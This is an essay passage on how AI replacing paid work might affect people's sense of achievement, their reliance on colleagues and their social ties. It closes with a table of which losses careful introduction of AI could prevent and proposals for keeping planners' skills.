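In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, Knell and Rüther (2023) reject Danaher's suggestion that people could find enough meaning in game-like activities. But they argue that a life without paid work, though it loses some sources of meaning, can be meaningful enough in other ways. A father who teaches his daughter to swim isn't playing a game, and he may not care that a machine could teach her faster.

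Large projects also let people share an achievement that none of them could have managed alone. Everyone who worked on Apollo could say they had helped to put a man on the Moon, even those who had only tested valves. If robots and AI agents built a lunar base, most of the people who would otherwise have worked on it would be spectators. They might still feel proud, as football supporters do when their team wins, but they couldn't say they had helped to build it.

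### Whether people would still need one another

People who work together also come to rely on one another. The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* that advanced AI will gradually weaken this reliance. He expects AI's greatest effects to come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well" rather than from machines that threaten human survival. He describes his account as speculative.

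A new engineer who doesn't understand her company's payment system has to ask a colleague who does. She learns how the system works and who is patient, and the colleague who helps her can expect a favour later. If she asks an AI instead, she may get a better answer sooner, and she doesn't have to admit her ignorance. But she and her colleague may never get to know each other, and they may not notice what they have missed.

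There is still little evidence that this is happening. When Anthropic surveyed and interviewed its own engineers and researchers in 2025, some said they now asked Claude questions they would once have asked colleagues. Some experienced staff said junior colleagues came to them less often. These were people at an AI company describing their own habits, so they may not be typical. Firms may also have less reason to pair people up, as the Procter & Gamble trial suggested. In the six-month trial at 66 firms, though, an AI assistant cut the time people spent on email but not in meetings.

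Colleagues who ask one another fewer questions don't necessarily have weaker ties. If they no longer interrupt one another about passwords, they might have more time for lunch together. It would be more worrying if they also stopped asking for advice about difficult decisions, since those conversations require more trust. Researchers could test whether ties weaken by following the same teams for several years and recording whom people turn to when they are in trouble, as well as how many messages they send.

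### What people would gain, and what they could still do together

Many people would be glad to give up much of the work of coordinating a project, such as chasing late replies, sitting through meetings that concern someone else, and rewriting a schedule because one supplier is ill. A head teacher who no longer had to draw up timetables could spend the time with pupils, and a parent who no longer had to attend a late meeting could be home for dinner.

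Needing other people can also be oppressive. An employee who depends on her manager for a reference may put up with bullying. A farmer who can't bring in the harvest without his neighbours may have to hide his religion or politics from them. Many large projects have relied on people who had no real choice about taking part. If AI did the work and people had an income without working, they could leave a bad manager or a narrow-minded village, and those who stayed would be staying by choice.

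They would also still have plenty of reasons to organise activities together. People join choirs to sing, congregations meet to worship, and football teams exist so that their members can play. Machines couldn't do these things for them, however well they performed. Such groups have to choose leaders, agree on times and deal with members who don't turn up. Their members can make the kind of joint commitment that Gilbert describes, and they may take it more seriously than many employees take their company's mission.

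If AI took over people's jobs, they could have as much company as before, depending on how they used their time. A woman who spends ten hours of a forty-hour working week talking with colleagues could spend ten hours a week with a choir and a football club instead, and still have thirty hours left. But she gets company at work without arranging it, and she would have to find the clubs and keep going to them. That would probably be easiest for confident people with money and friends.

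Chosen groups are also easier to leave. Choir members who can't agree on what to sing can form two choirs, but engineers building one railway have to settle on a single gauge, even if they dislike each other. People who worked only with those they had chosen might get less practice at reaching agreement with everyone else, which they would still need to do as citizens. This loss would vary a great deal, since some clubs bring very different people together and many workplaces don't.

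The hardest thing for clubs to replace is the knowledge that other people depend on you. Members of a volunteer lifeboat crew choose to join, but they train in bad weather because somebody may drown if they don't. If robots rescued people more reliably, the crew could keep meeting and rowing, and might enjoy it more without the danger, but nobody's life would depend on them.

### Which losses depend on how AI is introduced

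Some of these losses would follow from AI doing the work, however carefully people introduced it. Firms and governments could avoid others by making different choices.

| | What careful introduction could protect | What people would lose anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The ability to judge plans, if people regularly make some without AI | Practice on decisions where the result depends on them |
| Self-government | Public choice of aims, and a right to challenge decisions | A full understanding of plans too complex for anyone to follow |
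| Achievement | Difficult work that people choose to keep | The knowledge that the result needed their effort |
| Social ties | Time together, and experienced staff who still teach new ones | The need to ask colleagues for help |

Scripter argues that warehouse workers who follow an algorithm's route haven't lost much of an achievement, since choosing a path between shelves was never a great one. But they do lose control over their own work. The company could choose to return some of it by letting them plan their own shifts or pick between routes, while the AI still kept track of the stock.

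Similarly, a firm could have its planners write a short plan before they saw the AI's, so that they kept reasoning instead of just asking for answers. If each of 20 planners spent one day in 20 working without AI, the firm would give up the equivalent of one full-time job. That is a modest loss, but a competitor could avoid it by dropping the practice, and might do better for years before anything went wrong. Airlines are less tempted to cut training because regulators require all of them to keep their pilots trained. Governments could set a similar rule for the people who oversee hospitals, power grids and ports, though they would have less reason to require it of a firm that sells garden furniture.
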